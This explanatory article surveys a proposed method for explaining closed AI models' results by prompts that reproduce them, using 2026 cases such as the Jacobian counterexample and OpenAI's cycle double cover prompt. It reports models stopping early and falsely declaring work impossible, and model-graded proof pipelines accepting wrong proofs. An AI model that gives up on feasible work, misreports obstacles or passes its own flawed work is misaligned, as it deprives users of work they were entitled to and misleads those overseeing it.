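# Explaining closed AI models through prompts that reproduce their results

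## What does it mean to explain a closed model by a prompt?

Explaining a closed AI model by a prompt is a proposed way to find out how the model reached a result when outsiders cannot inspect its workings. Someone writes a prompt, gives it to a fresh copy of the model that has seen none of the original work, and checks whether the copy reaches the same result. If it does, the prompt explains the result by showing ideas that lead the model to it. The method has no settled name. No large study has tested it directly, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments. Demand for such explanations grew in 2026, when language models began to settle open mathematical problems faster than people could work out where the solutions came from.

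### A counterexample without a history

The clearest case concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. A polynomial map turns a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens space, so it can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map then undoes it everywhere.

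Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample on July 19, 2026, in a social media post casual enough to supply the headline of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Alpöge had found it with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models. In three variables, the map is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

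The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can check this by hand. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke up the next morning someone had checked the result in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in Isabelle, another proof checker.

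So the result is correct, but it is unclear how it was found. Even van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the counterexample, beyond the fact that he had used AI. The formula looks as if it should not exist. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant of a degree-seven map like this one could have degree 18, which leaves more than a thousand coefficients that must all vanish, while a generic polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI supplied no explanation. They explain which products of variables occur in the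 formula, but leave the coefficients of those products as an open problem.

Alpöge did not publish the conversation with Fable. In replies to the forum user j2kun, one commenter objected to this, and another answered that the conversation would not have helped much because Anthropic no longer provides logs of the model's actual thinking.

### What a closed model hides

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Its context is the text it is working from, which includes the user's request, any instructions the company adds out of sight, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. This random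 selection, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce a proof in one run and nothing useful in the next.

Models meant for hard problems write at length before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. According to the programmer Armin Ronacher, when a model behind OpenAI's interface emits a token that opens its "analysis" channel, a parser diverts the text that follows into a separate stream. Ronacher presumes that, for closed models, a simpler model then redacts and condenses that stream into the trace summary the user receives. Ronacher also notes that in GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released with open weights, the amount of reasoning depends on a line in the instructions at the start of the context, such as "Reasoning: low". Two runs of the same request can therefore start from different contexts without the user's knowledge.

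A company can close a model in three ways, and they get in the way of the prompt method to very different degrees.

When a model's weights are hidden, customers can send it prompts but cannot look inside it, alter it, or keep a copy in case the company retires it. This hardly hinders the method, which needs only prompts and answers. If the company still shows full reasoning traces, customers can also read how each new run proceeded.

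Hidden traces are a bigger obstacle. A customer can still run the prompt and count the successes, but has only the final write-up, and perhaps a summary, for comparing the routes that different runs took, meaning the ideas and steps that led from the problem to the result. Fable 5's traces and weights are both hidden. It had been publicly available since June 9, so outsiders could at least try prompts on it.

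Outside researchers can't run prompts on an unreleased model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad set of results from an "internal frontier model", along with formal proofs in Lean. Readers can check the proofs, but only OpenAI and people it gives access to the model can prompt it to find them again. Everyone else has to try the prompt on a different model and hope that what they learn also applies to OpenAI's.

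A model asked in a new conversation how it got a result has no access to the original run unless somebody pastes it in. Someone asked Claude about the Jacobian map, and j2kun quoted its reply that the seed was "almost certainly" an old rational example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin. In the same chat, Claude remarked that it was odd to admire something it "can't remember doing". Its answer about the seed was a guess from the same public evidence that everyone else had.

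### The procedure

The forum user SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, proposed the prompt method for exactly this case and tried it out. SonOfLilit showed one copy of Fable the counterexample and asked it for a write-up of how to arrive there, without spoilers. A second copy, with a clean context, then tried to follow the write-up. When it succeeded, the first copy cut details. When it failed, SonOfLilit passed a status report back to the first copy and asked where the other had gone astray and how to edit the prompt to prevent that. Set out as a general test, the method goes like this:

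1. Fix the result, and decide in advance what counts as reaching it. This is less trivial than it sounds. Van den Essen derived a map with determinant −1/9 whose formula looks quite different from Alpöge's, yet rescaling the variables turns one into the other. A checker that compared the formulas symbol by symbol would have recorded a failure.
2. Obtain a candidate for the reproducing prompt. It can come from a model that has seen the result, as SonOfLilit's did, from a person who knows a proof, or from company staff who can read the original trace.
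3. Clear the context. The fresh run gets the reproducing prompt and nothing else from the original run: no earlier conversation, no stored memory, no files. Web access needs a decision too, since the result may by now be online.
4. Run the prompt many times under the same settings, and run the bare problem, without hints, equally often.
5. Check every output. For mathematics a proof checker or a few lines of algebra software will often do. In other fields this may be the hardest part.
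6. Record the success rate, then shorten or extend the prompt and start again from a clean context.

Counting successes and failures matters because the model's outputs are sampled. Suppose a prompt works once in twenty runs. Someone who tries it twenty times has a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and could post that run as proof that the prompt works. The test should measure how much the prompt raises the success rate above that of the bare problem, and a handful of failures on the bare problem is too few to estimate this well. Even twenty failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 14 percent. SonOfLilit's post describes a hobby project that stopped when it was time to sleep. It links to one successful run and gives no rates.

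More than a month before the Jacobian announcement, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, had used much the same procedure for a different purpose. They had a long proof about a simple learning rule that splits the data into three blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote, and they wanted a shorter proof. They wrote a prompt with the problem statement and a short list of hints drawn from the long proof, then repeatedly removed hints and reran it to see whether GPT-5.5 Pro could still recover the main steps in some runs. Given only the problem statement, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof. With the final hints, which included which conditional probabilities to study, GPT-5.5 Pro "sometimes" produced versions of the main construction.

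Their appendix includes the prompt, so this attempt is the better documented of the two, although the only success rate given is "sometimes". It was also not an attempt to explain a closed model. Rawal had found the original proof before language models helped to simplify it, so the proof did not come from a model's hidden trace.

### Two relatives of the method

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also searches over prompts, but to explain image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It requires access only to those probabilities. In each round t, a text-to-image model G turns a text description pₜ into a picture xₜ = G(pₜ), and the classifier φ returns a score sₜ = φ(xₜ)ⱼ for the class of interest j. Two quantities guide the next description. The trend is the score minus a moving average of earlier scores, and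 the intensity is max(0, τ − sₜ), the amount by which the score falls short of a chosen threshold τ. Lookup tables translate both into short English instructions, which one language-model agent uses to criticise the description before another rewrites it. After many rounds, the words that went with the highest scores form a description of what the classifier responds to. On several tasks, including finding misleading correlations that a classifier had picked up in training, UNBOX performed competitively with methods that read the classifier's weights.

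In both UNBOX and explanation by a reproducing prompt, text goes into a black box, and the text that gets the desired response serves as the explanation. But UNBOX describes how the classifier tends to respond across many possible pictures, whereas a reproducing prompt concerns one run on one problem. Carnemolla and colleagues could also check their descriptions against the true class names and captions of the training images. Outsiders have nothing comparable for checking an explanation of how Fable 5 found its map.

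The other related method comes from automated proof writing, and it shows why the clean context matters. In many pipelines, one copy of a model writes a proof, another copy grades it, and the writer revises. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, found that this process can settle on a wrong proof that the grader accepts. They cite an earlier pipeline that, on 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, produced a solution its own grader gave full marks in five independent calls, although most of the solutions were completely wrong. They attribute this to contamination, meaning that a grader with a plausible argument in its context tends to overlook the gaps in it. So they extract the lemmas, the intermediate claims on which a proof rests, and give each lemma and its negation to fresh solvers without the surrounding proof. The pipeline saves whatever the solvers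 prove for use in later attempts. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, their pipeline scored 67.1 percent on those 30 problems, at about $31 a problem.

Dang and colleagues use the fresh run to test whether a claim is true. Anthropic describes a similar check in its account of Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function, where subagents re-proved a new finding from scratch. Neither check was meant to recover how anyone first thought of the claim. The lemma check also gives the solvers the claim's negation, so they have a fair chance of refuting the claim, whereas a reproducing prompt pushes the fresh run in only one direction.

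### Four questions a reproduction might answer

Saying that a prompt explains a result it reproduces could mean at least four things, and a single success rate is relevant to only some of them.

Explaining a closed model by a prompt could mean showing that its result is repeatable and that the original run wasn't just lucky. This hardly requires a reproducing prompt. The most direct test is to run the model repeatedly on the original request, or on the bare problem if the request is secret. Each hint added to the prompt makes the test less direct.

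It could also mean finding out what information is enough for a model to reproduce the result. The procedure suits this question best, because removing hints one at a time shows which ones the model can do without. But the answer holds only for the model tested. *MathAdv* (2026) reports an experiment that gave four models hints in ordinary language while they constructed proofs in Lean. The hints improved the performance of two general-purpose DeepSeek models and substantially reduced that of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in formal proofs. So a prompt may fail on a public model but be sufficient for the unreleased model that found the result, or the reverse.

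The Jacobian case gives reason for caution about inferring how the original run reached its answer. SonOfLilit's hints steer towards a composition of two simpler functions whose determinants, x and c/x, cancel. Van den Essen starts from x + x²y + x³z as one component of the map and makes the simplest available choice at every later step. Tao builds the map by multiplying polynomials. The last two routes end at Alpöge's map, up to a change of coordinates, so we cannot tell from the map alone which of them Fable took, if it took either. Both are reconstructions, and van den Essen says he chose his starting component while looking at Alpöge's example. The learning-theory case also gives reason for caution, because one run of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's distilled prompt led to a recursive argument shorter than the proof the hints came from. This suited them, since they wanted a better proof, but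 it would have misled anyone who read the run as a record of the original reasoning. The original trace would be better evidence, though there would still be doubts about its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning matches what caused the answer.

A final question is whether anyone understands the result once a prompt has reproduced it. Buzzard's standard, as Roytburg reports it, is that an idea has to fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from it yourself. In the prompt method, a machine regenerates the result, so the prompt may work without any person meeting that standard.

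(Correction: the last sentence should read "The prompt method borrows the regenerating and hands it to a machine, which looks like a small change until one asks who ends up with the understanding.")

Within days, people understood much of the Jacobian counterexample without access to Fable's reasoning. Tao's version starts from the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial, which is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so three different pairs give the same product, which is why the map sends three points to one. A condition that stops the two factors from sharing a root ensures that nearby pairs have different products. The construction must then be cut down to three dimensions, and one kind of cut gives a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional complex space. Tao admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that last step.

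Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, took a different geometric account, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and extended it to every dimension above two. Fable 5 assisted in the proofs. Producing new examples is decent evidence of understanding, and it did not require knowing how the first one was found. A working prompt does not guarantee that understanding, since SonOfLilit had one but reported only partially following what Fable was doing with it.

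## What have laboratories published about how closed models reached their results?

The Jacobian counterexample was one of a series of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. The companies usually gave outsiders what they needed to check a result, but said much less about how the model had reached it. Of the results below, only July's cycle double cover proof came with both the full original prompt and a model that the public could run it on.

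Most of the later results came with a proof in Lean. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. A successful check does not show how anyone found the proof.

| Result | Could outsiders run the model? | Prompt | Account of the reasoning | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
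| First Proof attempts (OpenAI, February) | No | Patterns written afterwards | No clear transcripts | Expert review |
| Unit-distance disproof (OpenAI, May) | No | None in the announcement | Abridged reasoning trace | Expert review |
| Cycle double cover proof (OpenAI, July) | Yes | Full text | None known | Three-page proof, Lean |
| Ten results (OpenAI, August) | Not the version used | None | Narration by the model | Lean |
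| Zeros of the zeta function (Anthropic, August) | No | Described and quoted in part | Transcripts, Claude's explanation | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | No | Offered privately to two mathematicians | Description of how staff steered the agents | Lean |
| 372 results (OpenAI, October) | No | For ten results | Summaries for ten results | Lean for 42 percent |
| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic, November) | Unclear | Unclear | A mathematician's own account | Lean |
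| Four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (OpenAI, December) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Lean for one of two proofs |

### A weekend sprint and an abridged trace

First Proof is a challenge of ten research problems. Their authors had solved them but not published the solutions, so no model could have read the answers. OpenAI shared attempts at all ten on February 14. A week later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct and conceded that a sixth, which it had first believed correct, was wrong.

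An outsider could hardly repeat the exercise. The model was still in training and improving while staff tried it on the problems, so no single fixed model produced the five proofs. Although the challenge rules barred human help, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify some arguments after experts had commented. They also used ChatGPT to help with checking and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers also kept no clear record of the transcripts.

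OpenAI then added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples meant to simulate what its staff had done by hand, which is closer to the prompt method than anything else in these releases. Its researchers said they now had a technique that would produce similar results without human involvement, but The Stack reports that they had tried it on only one proof. That is too few to establish a success rate, and without clear transcripts it is hard to tell how closely the written patterns match what people typed in February.

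The published record was better in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit-distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n, as it does in a suitably scaled square grid. OpenAI reported that the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model used more complicated number systems, called number fields, and let their degree (roughly, their number of dimensions) grow without limit.

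OpenAI published the proof with an abridged reasoning trace and a link to a companion paper by outside mathematicians. It also reran its models on the problem with varying amounts of computation and charted how often they succeeded. This directly tested whether the original run was just lucky, although only OpenAI could carry out the test.

An abridged trace can show reasoning that a reader would have trouble recovering from the finished proof. The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), quotes a passage in which the model wrote that the best arrangements can in principle be algebraic, though perhaps of enormous degree. The model then raised the possibility that the enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples, and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

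The trace was less helpful in explaining why the model built its number fields in a tower whose degrees are powers of three, when powers of two would make the notation a bit simpler. Alon and colleagues call the reason unclear. They cite one line of the trace, a remark that the simpler towers might have "nuisances". Readers of the abridged trace can't tell whether the model thought no further about this or whether the rest was cut.

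### The cycle double cover prompt

In July OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a cycle double cover is a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. A bridge, which is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph, can't belong to any loop. Several mathematicians conjectured, mostly in the 1970s, that every finite graph without bridges has a cycle double cover.

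In OpenAI's *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, the argument takes three pages with references. Older work reduces the problem to graphs in which exactly three edges meet at each point. Another known result, the 8-flow theorem, then gives each edge a label of three bits, not all zero, such that the three labels at any point add up to 000. (The addition goes bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.)

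The main step replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings that add up to it. For example, if the edges at a point carry the labels 001, 010 and 011, the pairs {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011} work, and each string that occurs there occurs exactly twice. If the same holds at every point, the pairs give a cover. For any string, the edges whose pair contains it form separate loops, because either two or none of them meet at each point. Together, the loops for all eight strings use each edge twice, because its pair has two members.

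Finding suitable pairs at one point is easy, but the choices made at the two ends of an edge may give it different pairs. Making them agree means solving a system of linear equations in bits. By a standard fact of linear algebra, the system has a solution unless a certain sum is 1 modulo 2. That sum counts each relevant edge twice, once from each end, so it is always 0.

OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains almost none of this. The prompt opens with definitions and an exact statement of the conjecture, then has the model assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists". Most of the rest is instructions for managing agents. The model may run up to 64 at once, must start them on different approaches, and should not tell most of them which approach is currently favoured, so that they don't all converge on it. It has to keep a register of approaches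 grouped by mathematical idea, mark an approach as blocked when it needs a missing lemma as hard as the conjecture, and assign some agents to look for flaws in every candidate proof. It may not return partial progress or an explanation of why the problem is hard.

The nearest thing to a mathematical hint is the phrase "flow formulations", one of eleven items in a list of things the agents might explore. The proof starts from a flow, but so might many failed attempts, and the prompt contains no mention of the 8-flow theorem, pairs of strings or the parity count. The instructions for checking contain a little more mathematics. In them, OpenAI lists errors that a false proof might contain, such as walks that repeat an edge and so only look like cycles, or an appeal to a statement equivalent to the conjecture. Whoever wrote that list knew the problem well. The assumption that a proof exists is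 also information, since it directs all 64 agents to try to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it, when the question was still open.

In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt is scaffolding to get the model to put in the effort. Howlett adds that many mathematicians have seen language models try to avoid hard problems by pointing to earlier failures, which would explain why OpenAI forbade the model to answer that the conjecture is open. If Sutherland is right, the prompt might well reproduce the proof but explain very little of it.

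If his reading is right, cutting the words "flow formulations" should hardly change the success rate, while cutting the instructions about persistence should lower it a lot. Anyone with access to the model could test this. There is already some doubt about what individual instructions did, because OpenAI told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, yet the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Neither the prompt document nor the proof gives the number of earlier runs or drafts of the prompt, so the success rate is unknown even for the full prompt.

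The proof is easy to check. Its text is public, and Spencer's further reading includes a Lean formalisation by OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. Citations would credit earlier work and help explain the proof by showing readers which earlier ideas it resembles.

### Narrations and transcripts

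On August 1 OpenAI announced results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. It said the main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model at the time. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model wrote the Lean proofs.

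This time OpenAI also released "a model's narration of its thinking process" for each solution. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the narration as a generated document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. Because the model had access to those traces, its narration is more likely to match the original reasoning than SonOfLilit's write-up for the Jacobian map was, but outsiders have nothing to compare it with.

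Willison wanted to see the prompts, and asked how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. OpenAI said the tokens needed to solve "these problems" cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to mean $2,000 for each problem, but it could also mean the total, and anyone planning to repeat the work would want to know which.

Anthropic disclosed much more about a result published the same month. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Anthropic released the paper, a Lean proof, a short note by two of its mathematicians, Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, and detailed transcripts.

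Those sessions involved little human input. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, then mostly sent encouragement like "keep going" while Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half.

The prompt therefore named a different problem from the one on which Claude made progress. If Anthropic ran it again from a clean context, Claude might prove the same bound, make progress on something else, or make no progress at all. The words "take a real stab" would not explain why, so any explanation has to come from the transcripts.

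### When the prompt is only part of the input

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. In September an internal OpenAI system proved that this can happen in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. OpenAI used a model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. It released a write-up and a Lean proof but has kept the model private.

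OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff steered the agents. They gave some groups versions of the problem asking for a proof of smoothness, and others versions asking for a disproof. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours settling a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them among the groups. The group that found the proof, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance. It succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started, and solving the problem took 2.7 million messages and some 130 billion output tokens.

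It is hard to say which prompt would count as reproducing the result in a case like this. The last prompts already included results that other agents had worked out, so reproducing the final result from them would not explain those earlier results. The first prompts included little beyond the problem, so a new run from them would have to repeat something like the whole effort, which few outsiders could afford.

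The prompts also became evidence in a dispute. OpenAI had begun work after hearing rumours that it later connected with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied any influence: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." OpenAI says it offered to show the two mathematicians all its prompts, but other people cannot check them. Even a complete set of prompts might not settle the matter, because prompts don't show what a model learned in training. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

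Human guidance matters in the Riemann case too. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof in Lean instead of writing a paper, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. The proof is 17 million lines long. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

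Alpöge did give an account of the discovery, which MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises. By his account, he had Claude start in an easier setting, then steered the work towards another where a pair of ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A prompt that reproduces this proof would have to include Alpöge's guidance or a substitute for it. His account is probably the best starting point for writing such a prompt, though it is one participant's memory of a long collaboration.

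OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture raises a different difficulty. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The release has six papers totalling about 465 pages, according to 杨's Chinese news report, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that OpenAI labels the papers as raw research output in its repository.

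The papers contain two proofs of the same result. One uses Khovanov homology, an algebraic tool from knot theory, and the other uses monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. Morrison, who helped develop the machinery behind the Khovanov proof, points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the Lean proof covers only the monopole route, and has invited others to help formalise the Khovanov one. At most one of the two proofs can be how the model first reached the result, but a test that checked only the result would count a fresh run as a success if it produced either.

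### What mathematicians asked for and what OpenAI supplied

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed mathematicians after OpenAI said, without giving details, that it had many new results. The group received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on September 29 as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

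The group wants papers that at least one mathematician fully understands to follow the usual practice of a preprint, peer review and talks. Its new rules concern results that nobody yet understands. For each one, it asked laboratories to publish the name of the model, the prompts, a "(summarized)" chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost. It strongly encouraged them to add material that helps explain the process, such as the model's first, unedited outputs. Laboratories should also explain how they came to use AI on the problem. When they release many results together, they should explain how they chose the problems and say how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

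Other requests were about making the mathematics usable. The group wanted citations to earlier work even where a model had found the same idea independently, papers in ordinary mathematical style, Lean proofs where possible, and a repository that no AI laboratory controls. It also asked for money to help people understand the results, and wanted the mathematical community, not the laboratories, to direct that work.

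OpenAI's October release came a week later. The company said it had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations, and that it was publishing details of the process to promote "scientific transparency and openness". It supplied ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on attempted problems and estimates of computing effort. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI put the papers on GitHub under its own account, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences.

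In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 problems, with prompts and summaries for only ten of the results. That is under 3 percent of the prompts and summaries the group had asked for. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it stopped at ten. Leech and colleagues also object that OpenAI calls the summaries "reasoning traces" when they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts.

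OpenAI disclosed more about failures. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced a result on 372, or roughly 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate of full solutions is about 6 percent. These rates are a useful warning for anyone rerunning one of the ten published prompts, which all come from successes. But an overall rate can't show how often the model would solve any particular problem. It would be the same if the model always solved a few hundred of the problems and never the others, or if it had a small chance on each.

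The averages may also hide the most interesting case. One of the October papers proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

Some of the disagreement is about principle. The advisory group first recommended that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI maintained that such testing is important because it speeds up work on tools for scientists, and said it was working towards a responsible release of the model. Until the model is released, outsiders can only try the ten prompts on other models. The group asked for summarised reasoning, so a laboratory could follow all its recommendations without releasing any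 full reasoning traces.

Terence Tao had complained about the evidence in more general terms in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. They have not published the prompts and conversations behind the results, so human insight may have steered the models to an unknown degree. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. October's statistics partly answer these objections for OpenAI's batch as a whole, but they add little information about human steering for 362 of the 372 results.

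### Has anyone outside rerun a prompt?

Outsiders have rerun many parts of these releases, but mostly the checks. Leech and colleagues link to an independent replication of the Lean check for the zero-free region of the zeta function, and several groups have replayed the Riemann proof. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the cycle double cover prompt with a count of successes and failures, even though the model was public. Cost may be one reason, since a run can use up to 64 agents. Another may be that the proof was put online with the prompt, which makes a later success harder to interpret.

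The closest outside experiment, described in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), used new problems. Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, had Claude look through a public list of open problems in algebraic combinatorics and pick the three most promising for an autonomous run. He then had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra work on them, using prompts he describes as "completely devoid of mathematical content", followed by variations on "Keep going!" The models struggled with one problem and produced apparent solutions to the other two in a couple of hours. Anderson put the details online, but he had not formalised the solutions or checked them carefully.

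Two unverified solutions to problems that a model had picked as promising aren't enough to estimate a success rate. The experiment is still relevant to interpreting the laboratories' prompts, because Anderson's messages were much like Sumner's but led to work on entirely different mathematics. Whatever was specific to each solution must have come from the problem statement, the model and chance.

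Success rates come from benchmarks, which test models on many problems without trying to reproduce any earlier result. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 Erdős problems that were open as of August 2026, with the same published setup, a budget of $300 a problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, and the other four solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which may have reduced the number they solved, and Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty and interest.

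In First Proof's second round, the organisers also took over running the models. They sent 39 submissions from four AI systems to thirty expert referees, who did not know which system had written which proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

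## Could the prompt already contain the answer?

A prompt may reproduce a result only because its writer included information that gives away the result or its decisive step. This is called leakage, and the Jacobian counterexample shows how widely its degree can vary.

At one extreme, a prompt could include Alpöge's formula and ask the fresh run to confirm that it refutes the conjecture. Almost any current model would succeed, but nobody would learn where the formula came from. At the other extreme, a prompt could contain only the conjecture and an instruction to keep trying. If that worked, the ideas would all have come from the model, but the prompt wouldn't explain how the model found them, because the same instruction would suit any hard problem.

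Prompts between these extremes are hard to judge. Suppose a prompt includes x + x²y + x³z as a possible component of the map. The polynomial is only about a dozen characters long, but it was the starting point for van den Essen's whole construction. If finding it was most of the difficulty, including it reveals more of the answer than a page of general advice about polynomial maps would.

### When encouragement is enough

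Prompts without mathematical content can make a difference, because models often stop early. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) argues that wrong beliefs about their own abilities hold models back. He finds that the prompts behind one cryptographic discovery by Anthropic's Claude Mythos were little more than a request for a breakthrough and a reminder every few hours to keep looking, while the model kept trying to give up. He also cites a DeepSeek-R1 output stating that the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks takes 1,023 moves and that writing them all out is impossible, although a language model can do this.

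Those are anecdotes, but there is also some quantitative evidence. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked seven AI agents to produce Lean proofs for 40 mathematical problems that had been open until 2026, with three hours per problem and no web access. In one version of the test, the session ended whenever the agent stopped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes. In the other, software resumed the session and told the agent how much time remained, until the agent submitted something that passed a preliminary check or the time ran out. This raised Sonnet's score from 0 problems to 4, GPT-6.1 Sol's from 2 to 7 and GPT-6 Luna's from 0 to 2. The scores of the other four models, which have open weights and tended to work longer anyway, changed by at most two problems in either direction.

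Each agent attempted each problem only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. The resumed sessions also gave the agents more working time, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of being told to go on. Most of Sonnet's resumed attempts stalled despite the reminders, with the model repeating that no progress was possible.

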